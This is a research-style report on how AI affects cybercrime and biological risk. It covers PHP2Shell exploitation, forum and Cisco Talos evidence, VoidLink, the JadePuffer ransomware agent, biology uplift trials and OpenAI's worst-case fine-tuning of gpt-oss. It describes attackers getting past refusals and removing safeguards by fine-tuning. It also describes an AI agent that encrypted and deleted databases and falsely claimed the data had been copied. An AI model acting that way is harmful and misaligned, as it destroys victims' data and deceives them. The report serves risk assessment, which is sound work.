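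Even so, most early attempts seem to have failed. Cloudflare had counted millions by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. A day later, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the operators of a Mirai botnet were trying too, still with no confirmed success. By then, researchers had found a way around ASLR, a defence that makes exploits less reliable by changing where a program keeps its data in memory. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed,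 but mass attacks remain elusive*.

The most likely reason for the difference from 2017 is that the Shadow Brokers published finished exploits that the NSA had used for years. The PHP leak gave attackers only information about a flaw, so they still had to write a reliable exploit. This supports Halstead and Righetti's view that exploits are the bottleneck. It also suggests that the AI help available to most attackers in October 2026 was not enough to produce a mass attack within days, even on a target as common as PHP.

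The PHP flaws were also less useful for a destructive worm. A successful attacker gains only the rights of the account that runs the website, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). Those rights are normally limited, so an attacker would usually need another exploit to take over the whole server, whereas EternalBlue gave full control immediately.

Reports from late October cover too short a period to rule out a later attack. WannaCry appeared 28 days after the Shadow Brokers leak, and the same point after the first PHP attempts is 14 November. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described another flaw that would not receive an emergency patch.

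Fast defensive action may have prevented some attacks. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. An estimate based only on successful attacks would leave out the work and disruption these precautions involved.

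## What language models have added to cybercrime

In 2021 OpenAI examined whether criminals could benefit from Codex, its early model for writing computer code. It judged that Codex did not make malware materially easier to develop and was no more efficient or effective for attackers than conventional tools. Codex struggled to write complete malicious programs, although it had no trouble writing components such as code that encrypts every file in a folder. It was worse than even basic scanning tools at finding flaws in software. The one possible exception OpenAI saw was that a model could write many versions of the same malware, making it harder for antivirus programs to recognise.

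OpenAI expected stronger models to change this assessment, and they have. Researchers used AI to help find the PHP flaws of October 2026. Models also now work as agents, which run commands on a computer and use the results to choose the next step. Codex could only suggest code, and attackers already had plenty of free code. An agent can also try to break into a network and search it, which the leaked ransomware builders could not do.

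### What criminals write on forums

The broadest evidence on how criminals use these abilities comes from their own discussions. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding". They kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Two researchers read 3,203 of these threads closely, and one of them went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

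The share of threads that show real use is hard to estimate. A small open-weight model sorted the threads and labelled 1,821, or 1.9 percent, as people describing their own use of AI for coding or hacking. Hughes and colleagues read the threads and found that its labels were almost always wrong, so they do not rely on that figure. The model was better at picking out threads about AI coding of any kind. It flagged 2,603, and roughly 80 percent of these were relevant, which is about 2.1 percent of all the threads. But many people in those threads were only talking about the subject, and nobody counted the relevant threads that the model missed. The random samples also turned up uses of AI that were much more common but entirely absent from the model's selection. The close reading is therefore better evidence than any of the percentages.

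Hughes and colleagues found a lot of interest in AI on cybercrime forums but little change in how people commit crimes. AI helped most in schemes that were already heavily automated, such as mass-producing web pages for advertising revenue, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams. In hacking, people who could already program saved time looking up errors, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from AI. The study found no credible account of a forum member using AI to discover a new flaw, and no market for AI agents that would run botnets or cash out stolen money.

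Chatbots sold specifically for crime attracted many requests for free access but few reports of success. People who said they had developed one of these products described it as just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

The beginners struggle in much the same way as the people who could not get Zeus to work. An assistant can answer their questions, but several forum members warned that someone who doesn't understand programming cannot tell which part of the code has failed or what to ask next. By their account, AI reduces the skill needed but does not eliminate it. Where a working script is already free, code from a model mostly replaces something the criminal could have downloaded.

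### What forums and incident reports leave out

Open forums attract people who want help or customers. A skilled criminal with a working method has good reason to hide it from competitors and the police, and may discuss it only in private groups. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not cover closed groups or larger criminal organisations, and that some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram. Their data also end in December 2025, before most of the incidents described below.

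They reply that successful methods in cybercrime are normally sold as products, so if AI had made attacks much easier, someone should have been selling tools or tutorials on the forums. The argument is good for mass-market tools, since criminals were using the leaked ransomware builders almost immediately. It is weaker for a small group that builds a system for its own use.

ZeroFox, a security company, saw a sharp rise in crime chatbots and stolen AI accounts in the first half of 2026, but had not yet found anyone selling a packaged kit for attacks run by AI agents. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reported that underground markets were selling AI-powered hacking services and customised models.

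Incident reports have the opposite bias. Security companies publish cases that are new or alarming, partly because they sell protection against such attacks, and have little reason to write up an ordinary attack in which AI made no difference. Investigators also tend to learn about AI's role only when an attacker makes a mistake, such as leaving files on an open server. These reports can establish that criminals have done something with AI, but not how common it is.

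### Chat logs recovered by Cisco Talos

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, is based on such mistakes. Attackers had exposed records of their work with AI coding tools, including prompts, instruction files and the resulting programs. Talos used them to judge how skilled each person was and what the AI had done. Four of the cases show the range:

| Attacker | Skill | What AI did | Result |
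|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of a DDoS botnet | Little understanding of programming | Wrote the attack tools | Tools with basic functions; the model then resisted requests to fix them |
| French-speaking password thief | Novice to intermediate programmer, better at running attacks | Turned public exploit code into an automated system | Data from 54 targets, on a list of 9,180 |
| Sender of bulk email | Experienced with email, weak at programming | Built and maintained the whole platform | Persistent faults; Gmail limited the mail |
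| Portuguese-speaking security tester, possibly authorised for some of the work | Junior to intermediate | Chose and ran more than 500 commands | About 1.9 million password guesses in one test, none correct |

More ambitious operators got further. A Spanish-speaking attacker set up a persistent agent that probed apps inside Telegram. In at least one case, it copied a database of more than 1,300 users and prepared to withdraw funds. Another system, Hephaestus, divided each attack among more than a dozen specialised agents and could go from gathering information to establishing persistent access without human action. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

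Cisco Talos concluded that a person's existing skill largely determines how much AI adds. Novices could produce malicious tools but struggled to improve or repair them, while experts made very large gains. Hughes and colleagues also found that skilled people benefit more, but found only modest time savings. The results may differ because the logs are from a later date or because of the kind of people who appear in them.

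Most of these attackers had alternatives to AI. The botnet operator could have tried Mirai's public code and already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. AI therefore supplied the software, which matters less to a botnet than the supply of vulnerable devices. The password thief started from exploit code that anyone could download, and could have attacked some targets by hand. AI did the work of turning that code into a system that could attack thousands of targets. The operators of Hephaestus may well have been able to carry out each step themselves, but not to run so many attacks unattended.

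Even direct logs can make AI look more important than it was. One Turkish-speaking attacker exploited weak passwords to take over other people's computers and mine cryptocurrency on them. AI was present throughout the attacker's servers, but Talos found no conversation connecting it to the mining software. In another case, Russian-speaking hackers used an AI coding tool in attacks on seven companies, but many of the tool's commands failed until the hackers refined their instructions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*.

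The logs and the forums also give different impressions of safeguards. Forum members complained from late 2024 that ways around a model's refusals usually stopped working within days, and Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards add useful friction. Talos found that refusals stopped few of the people in its logs. Both can be true, because people who gave up after a refusal would leave little behind for Talos to find. The Spanish-speaking attacker switched to an uncensored model that did the work. A refusal mainly delays someone that determined and skilled. Others may find it harder to switch. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that open models still require considerable expertise and computing power.

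### VoidLink

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes what a capable programmer can do with AI. VoidLink is malware that hides on Linux servers and explores the cloud systems around them. Its quality first suggested a large development effort, but Check Point then found an open directory on the developer's server containing source code, plans and instructions for an AI coding assistant. Check Point concluded that one person had probably directed the entire project.

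The developer gave the assistant a small existing codebase and an outline of the design. The assistant produced detailed specifications and a schedule for three teams that apparently never existed, and an agent then wrote the program, VoidLink, in stages. Work seems to have begun in late November 2025. By 4 December, VoidLink was working and had more than 88,000 lines of code. When Check Point Research gave the recovered plans to a model in the same programming environment, the model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This supports the conclusion that AI wrote most of the original.

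The amount of time the developer saved is less certain. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) states that the work would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks, but that estimate comes from a schedule the AI wrote, which nobody had tested against human programmers. The developer could probably have built something similar without AI by working for months or hiring help, so the saving was probably still large. Check Point reported no victims, so the case is evidence about the effort needed to make malware, but not yet about harm.

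### JadePuffer

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported that an AI agent had carried out a ransomware attack (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). The agent entered a server through a flaw known since 2025, searched it for passwords and then attacked a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. Clark calls this the first documented case of ransomware that a language model ran from start to finish.

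The evidence that a model chose the individual steps is strong. The agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining why it picked a target. When a login failed, it sent a fix for the specific cause 31 seconds later. The evidence that it needed no human help is weaker. The agent connected to the database server with an administrator's login, and Sysdig did not see how it got that login. If the operator supplied it, a human had already solved one of the hardest parts of the attack.

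The attack failed as extortion. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so a victim who paid could not have recovered the records. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, although it also belongs to a live wallet that the operator might control. The agent's code included a claim that the deleted data had been copied first, but Clark found no evidence of a copy. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Walton's view that a human was directing the model and that the mistakes suggest an amateur.

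A competent criminal could have done all this without AI, since Clark acknowledges that none of the techniques were new or sophisticated. The leaked LockBit builder would have done the encryption better, because it produces a matching decryption program. But no builder could have got an amateur into the server or searched it for passwords. If Walton is right about the operator, AI probably made possible an attack that this person could not have managed alone. AI would then have added a new attacker, which is the kind of added harm that forum members' failed experiments seemed to rule out.

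The operator soon corrected the worst mistake. Less than three weeks after the first report, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) described a return to the same server with a proper ransomware program, which protects its encryption key so that the operator can recover it later. The ransom note gave the same contact address. The program targets about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, which can be expensive to replace. When the agent could not install the program directly, it wrote and revised a series of scripts and found a workaround in under six minutes. It is unclear whether a model or a person wrote the new ransomware, but the case suggests that a beginner's first failure with AI does not reliably predict how the next attempt will go.

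### From ability to harm

These cases show what some attackers have achieved, but most safety tests measure only what a model can do. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that to assess the risk, analysts also need to know whether attackers would adopt the ability, how often they would use it and how much damage would follow.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask during an intrusion. Each model agreed to help at least 90 percent of the time and answered between 33 and 55 percent of the questions correctly. The researchers judged the risk to be moderate because users still needed technical knowledge and the answers mostly sped up familiar methods.

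Phishing reports to the FBI did not increase notably between 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT's release gave scammers a tool that writes fluent emails. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a gradual rise in phishing until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free web addresses. That closure was much easier to see in the data than the arrival of free writing help. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing was probably not the bottleneck. Cormac Herley has argued that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, to find the most gullible victims. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools, and their figures end in 2024.

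The models they tested are now old, and they named developments that would change their assessment. One was automation of the work that follows a break-in, particularly with tools that anyone could get for free. JadePuffer shows that a model can now do much of this work. The lack of packaged kits in ZeroFox's findings suggests that such tools had not yet spread widely by mid-2026.

Murray and colleagues try to connect test scores to harm through nine scenarios that link results on two hacking benchmarks to the four factors of expected harm. AI raised the estimated harm in seven scenarios, with no single factor dominant, though the exact numbers are too uncertain to guide decisions. The team also divided each attack into steps from a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and causing the final damage. The agent in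 the JadePuffer case did all three across the server it entered first and the one it attacked next.

The model showed no consistent tendency for AI to help either skilled or unskilled attackers more. In the forum study and the Talos logs, however, skilled people gained more. These observations deserve more weight on this point because language models supplied most of the estimates in the scenarios. Even the human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attack would succeed. The model is therefore least reliable on whether AI is bringing in new criminals.

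### Which factors have changed

Of the four factors, attempts per actor has the strongest direct evidence of an increase. The password thief's system could work through thousands of targets, Hephaestus ran attacks unattended, and forum members used AI to produce spam in bulk. Some attackers also avoid paying for this extra work by using stolen company AI accounts, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Murray and colleagues never found attempts to be the largest contributor, but their simulated experts estimated the effect of AI systems from 2025, before most of these cases. It is still unknown whether AI has increased the total number of attacks, since a few attackers could be prolific while many others have changed nothing.

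The number of actors has probably grown less. JadePuffer's operator may be a newcomer whom AI made capable, and the botnet operator in the Talos logs obtained tools despite knowing little about programming. But many beginners on the forums tried AI without success. That could change quickly if someone packages a reliable agent, as the ransomware builders did for encryption.

AI may have raised skilled attackers' chance of success, because agents can diagnose their own errors and models have become better at finding flaws. No study has compared success rates for similar attackers with and without AI. The recorded rates are low, but that matters less when each attempt costs almost nothing. The password thief, for example, took data from about 0.6 percent of the listed targets.

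There is hardly any evidence on how AI affects the damage done by each successful attack. JadePuffer's lost key made the first attack worse for the victim and less profitable for the attacker. Incompetent use of AI can therefore increase damage too, but one case doesn't establish a trend.

AI has begun to ease some of the bottlenecks that leaked code left in place, mainly technical labour. Leaked ransomware did not break into networks or search them, and AI agents now do some of both. Help with breaking in matters less to a criminal with a little money, since access brokers already sell entry to many networks cheaply. AI may make more difference in searching the network afterwards, which takes skill and time that the purchase does not include.

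Other bottlenecks seem largely unchanged. None of these cases shows AI recruiting money mules, laundering a ransom without exposing the criminal, or giving a new gang a reputation for returning victims' data. Zeus-style banking fraud would therefore probably grow little even if its software and infections became free. Ransomware has more room to grow, because its operators do not need mules and because AI agents can already do part of the work between the break-in and the ransom note.

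## Trials that compare AI help with internet access in biology

Researchers have compared the success rates of similar people with and without AI on biology tasks, but nobody has done this for cybercriminals. In the biology trials, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet plus an AI model, then give both groups the same tasks. The internet-only group is the baseline, since it has only what is already available. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups' results should be due to the model or to chance.

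Researchers usually call the difference between the groups "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. These trials provide evidence about only one of the four factors of expected harm, the chance of success.

### The 2024 studies

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Each participant had five hours to answer written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for biologists with access to GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students with access. Neither difference was statistically significant. The larger difference among biologists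 may be due to their use of a special version of GPT-4 that never refused. The students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

In the same month, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a study by the research institute RAND in which teams wrote plans for a biological attack. According to Walsh (2024), RAND recruited 15 groups of three. It compared plans made with and without a language model and concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. Walsh argued that both studies were too limited to be conclusive.

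Neither study involved laboratory work. OpenAI noted that bioterrorism had been rare even though detailed instructions could be found with a quick internet search, and inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Models soon became much better at answering biology questions. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The research group Active Site then tested whether beginners could use this kind of help to get practical results, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the outcome in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

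From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

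The five tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
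| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but with only nine successes in total, the difference means little. It did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest gain was in cell culture, where it also succeeded about six days sooner, but the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that difference was significant (79.7 percent against 62.5 percent). This comparison is weaker because the people who kept attending may have differed between the two groups.

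Participants with AI also got further before failing. A larger share of them completed each step for 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. The estimate in the last row of the table suggests that AI gives a modest benefit on a typical task and that a gain of more than 2.6 times is unlikely. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

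Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's opinion of the models was lower in the eighth week than in the second.

### How much a null result rules out

A null result, in which researchers cannot distinguish an effect from zero, is good evidence of no effect only if the trial had enough statistical power, meaning that it was likely to detect an effect if one existed. Active Site had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The tasks proved much harder, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The test Hong and colleagues used would not have counted ten successes in the AI group as significantly more than five in the internet group; the AI group would have needed about 13.

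Suppose 6.6 percent of similar people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone. The interval in the table suggests that giving AI to 100 of them could plausibly mean anything from five fewer successes to eleven more. The trial gives better evidence about how many beginners succeed at all. Forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group, or about 21 people, to finish, but only four did. Mid-2025 models evidently could not make most beginners competent within eight weeks.

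Trials of written work can be larger because they don't require a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with 527 usable teams of non-experts.

OpenAI objected in 2024 to relying on significance tests alone. These tests are usually meant to prevent false alarms, but in a safety test, missing a real danger may be much worse. In OpenAI's own trial, the gain in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had not adjusted for making many comparisons at once.

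How to interpret a null result also depends on whether the model's safeguards were on. If they were, the model may have refused to help, so the result is weak evidence about an open-weight model whose users can remove its protections. Active Site's trial ran with the classifiers off, so it came closer to measuring what the models could contribute if safeguards failed. It probably overstates the help available from the same models with working safeguards.

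The participants differed from determined attackers in ways that could bias the result in either direction. They could not study at home, ask anyone for advice or continue after eight weeks, all of which an attacker could do. An attacker could also upload images for a model to examine, which 40 percent of the AI group never did. However, Active Site gave participants a working laboratory, a stock of materials and clearly defined goals, which an attacker would have to arrange independently. The tasks were harmless stand-ins, some of them simplified, and participants never had to combine them into one continuous project. Someone who completed them all might still be unable to make a dangerous virus, and the trial did not test whether AI would help more or less with the real work.

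AI's effect on one kind of attacker may not apply to another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, predicts that lone actors will gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while organised groups can pool their skills to make better use of the same information. States may gain relatively less because they are already capable, but a small improvement in their capabilities could matter more.

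### Trials of newer models

The models in Active Site's trial were already out of date when the results came out in February 2026. Studies of newer models have mostly tested written or computer-based work and have tended to find larger effects.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a factor of about 3.5. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio.

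In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial of Claude Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus that is difficult to work with. The method had already been published, so the trial tested whether AI adds anything to public knowledge. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the Mythos group's average was well above Anthropic's threshold for notable capability, which was 1.8 failures. Anthropic added that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

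In June, Anthropic reported another significant advantage over an internet-only group, this time for non-experts using Mythos 5 on chemical scenarios. In an exercise on protecting crops from disease, two of three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included specialists. Every team used Mythos 5, so the exercise suggests that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge but does not measure its advantage over the internet.

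By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This is the company's overall assessment, which no laboratory trial has confirmed.

The baseline is also changing. Anthropic measured the uplift from Mythos Preview relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead tests whether the company's new model helps novices more than Kimi K3, an existing open model. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, covered only one pathogen and involved no laboratory work, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

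### Small averages and large individual effects

A model can make little difference on average and still make a few people much more dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI does nothing for 95 percent of novices but raises the chance of success from zero to 40 percent for the other 5 percent, who are unusually good at checking its answers. The overall success rate rises by only 2 percentage points. A trial of Active Site's size could not detect this, because a group of 77 would have only one or two more successes. Among 1,000 people making a serious attempt, there would be 20 more successes, and if each could kill many people, those 20 would matter far more than the small average effect.

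The models in Active Site's trial often gave wrong advice, so losses among participants misled by it could also have cancelled out gains among those helped by good advice. Hong and colleagues compared participants by reasoning ability and by experience with biology and AI, and found no group that benefited more than the rest. They could make this comparison only for cell culture, because too few people completed the harder tasks, so they could have missed a small group with large gains.

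The best results therefore matter as well as the average. In 2024, OpenAI counted the answers that scored at least 8 out of 10 and found more of them with GPT-4 on almost every question, though again the differences were not statistically significant. In the Mythos Preview trial, the average improved, but the best protocol still contained two critical failures, the same number as with Opus 4.6.

### Published information and practical ability

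Everyone in Active Site's internet group could use search engines, online textbooks, scientific papers and instructional videos, but only five of the 76 completed the core tasks. Most had access to the information but could not use it well enough to finish, like the forum members who had the Zeus code but could not make it work. This is evidence against the claim that AI help must be harmless when the underlying knowledge is public, because most people with access to that knowledge still had much to gain from an assistant.

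People who expected mid-2025 models to pose little marginal risk when used by novices may well have been right, but the trial does not support their usual reason, which is that published knowledge is already enough. Published knowledge had not made the novices in the trial capable, and the models supplied too little of what they still lacked.

Whether better models would change this depends on what the novices lacked. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If this was the main obstacle, improving the written advice would help only a little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives evidence that bad advice was also a cause.

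Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined a task in which participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer, before starting the practical work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded, suggesting that the rest lacked practical skill. But many had also requested wrong materials, and then used those instead. By their count, only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Even with correct advice, the other participants might not have succeeded as often, because people who chose carefully may also have worked more carefully in the laboratory.

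Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that tacit knowledge covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks without supervision, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. The cell culture results fit the estimate for basic techniques, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at a task that the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. The low completion rate for the full sequence suggests that eight weeks of practice was not enough for most people to complete it.

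Even a large improvement in novices' laboratory success would not increase the overall risk proportionally. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. One probable reason is that novices account for only part of that likelihood, and a successful novice would still have to obtain materials and carry out an attack.

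## Releasing open weights when similar models exist: gpt-oss in 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, then compared it with models that anyone could already download. The biology trials compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights also has to consider what its model adds for people who already have another open model.

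### Why releasing weights is a hard case

A company that runs a model on its own servers can ban a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in 2024 that a company gives up all these options when it publishes the weights. Taking the files off a hosting site does little once people have downloaded them, because they can share copies. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

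Users can also run the model without the developer seeing what they do with it. The smaller gpt-oss model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Very large models usually run in commercial data centres, so legal requests to take them down may have more effect than requests aimed at small ones.

Refusals offer little lasting protection in open-weight models because users can train them away. Closed models have weak safeguards too. In tests described in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But developers can respond to a successful attack on a closed model, while they cannot change the copies of an open model that people already have.

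Nobody can recall an open model once it is in circulation. This is a reason for caution about releasing the first dangerous one, but it also means that withholding an equally capable model afterward may prevent little harm.

### The NTIA report

Marginal risk entered US policy through an NTIA report that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required. NTIA defined marginal risks and benefits as those that widely available weights add, compared with closed models or other technologies. This approach followed the framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. Most of the organisations that commented supported it, including Meta, which had an interest in the outcome because it publishes open models, but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

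The report covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could do serious harm. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. the risk is greater when the weights of such a model are widely available than when they are not;
2. the risk is greater from such models than from smaller AI models or from other technology, such as search engines;
3. future open models would add to the risk from those already released.

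A risk has to meet all three conditions, so the result depends largely on the closest alternative. In the earlier invented example comparing baselines, the new model added $0.2 million of yearly harm relative to existing open models, and at most that amount would meet all three. NTIA considered the third condition most relevant to policies that restrict releases, because such policies work best on models that are not yet public.

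NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The definition of marginal risk alone doesn't capture this, because a model that matches an existing one has almost no marginal risk, however dangerous both are.

The government could restrict open weights, monitor them or simply promote openness. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommends monitoring them and building the capacity to respond quickly to specific risks. The official summary, NTIA (2024), dates the recommendation to 30 July and limits it to systems available at the time.

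NTIA acknowledged that monitoring might produce evidence for restricting a model only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. A developer can avoid this problem by testing its own model before releasing it.

### The worst-case tests

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, had reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that refusal rates measure only the version the developer releases, which an attacker can change.

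They therefore acted as the attacker. They first rewarded a near-final version of the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, which did not reduce its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. The biology version learned to search the web and to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory procedures. The hacking version practised on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player exploits a flaw to retrieve hidden text.

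The imagined attacker had technical expertise and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker is far more capable than the novices in the Active Site trial, though novices could use a model that the attacker had modified and shared.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 with its refusals removed. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the threshold in its safety policy at which a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If gpt-oss performed worse than o3 even after the extra training, it was presumably below the threshold too.

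The table gives the scores in percent. The tacit knowledge test is multiple-choice, and the long-form questions cover the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find the error in a published laboratory procedure, and TroubleshootingBench does the same with unpublished procedures that experts had used themselves.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
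|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before extra training | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss after extra training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The score in the first row is zero because the model refused. Removing only the refusals raised it to 62.5, so we can infer very little from a refusal rate about what an altered model can do.

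o3 was clearly better than gpt-oss at finding errors in procedures and about equal on the other two tests. (Wallace and colleagues write that the trained gpt-oss was a point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but these scores put o3 a point ahead.)

The comparison with open models is less clear-cut. At least one open model roughly matched or beat the trained gpt-oss on the first two tests. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss scored a statistically significant 7.3 points higher than the best open model, a relative improvement of about 40 percent. Diagnosing failures is also the skill that Jia and colleagues expect beginners to take years to learn. Wallace and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the model posed a "minimal marginal risk" over existing open models.

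They had some grounds for this. The other open models had neither web access nor the extra training, so an attacker could probably have got better results from them than the table shows. But gpt-oss without web access or extra biology training still scored 23.7 on TroubleshootingBench with its refusals removed, 5.3 points ahead. The results fit a small increase in risk better than none, and Wallace and colleagues allow for a small amount of new biological capability.

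SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four other tests. On average, the trained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

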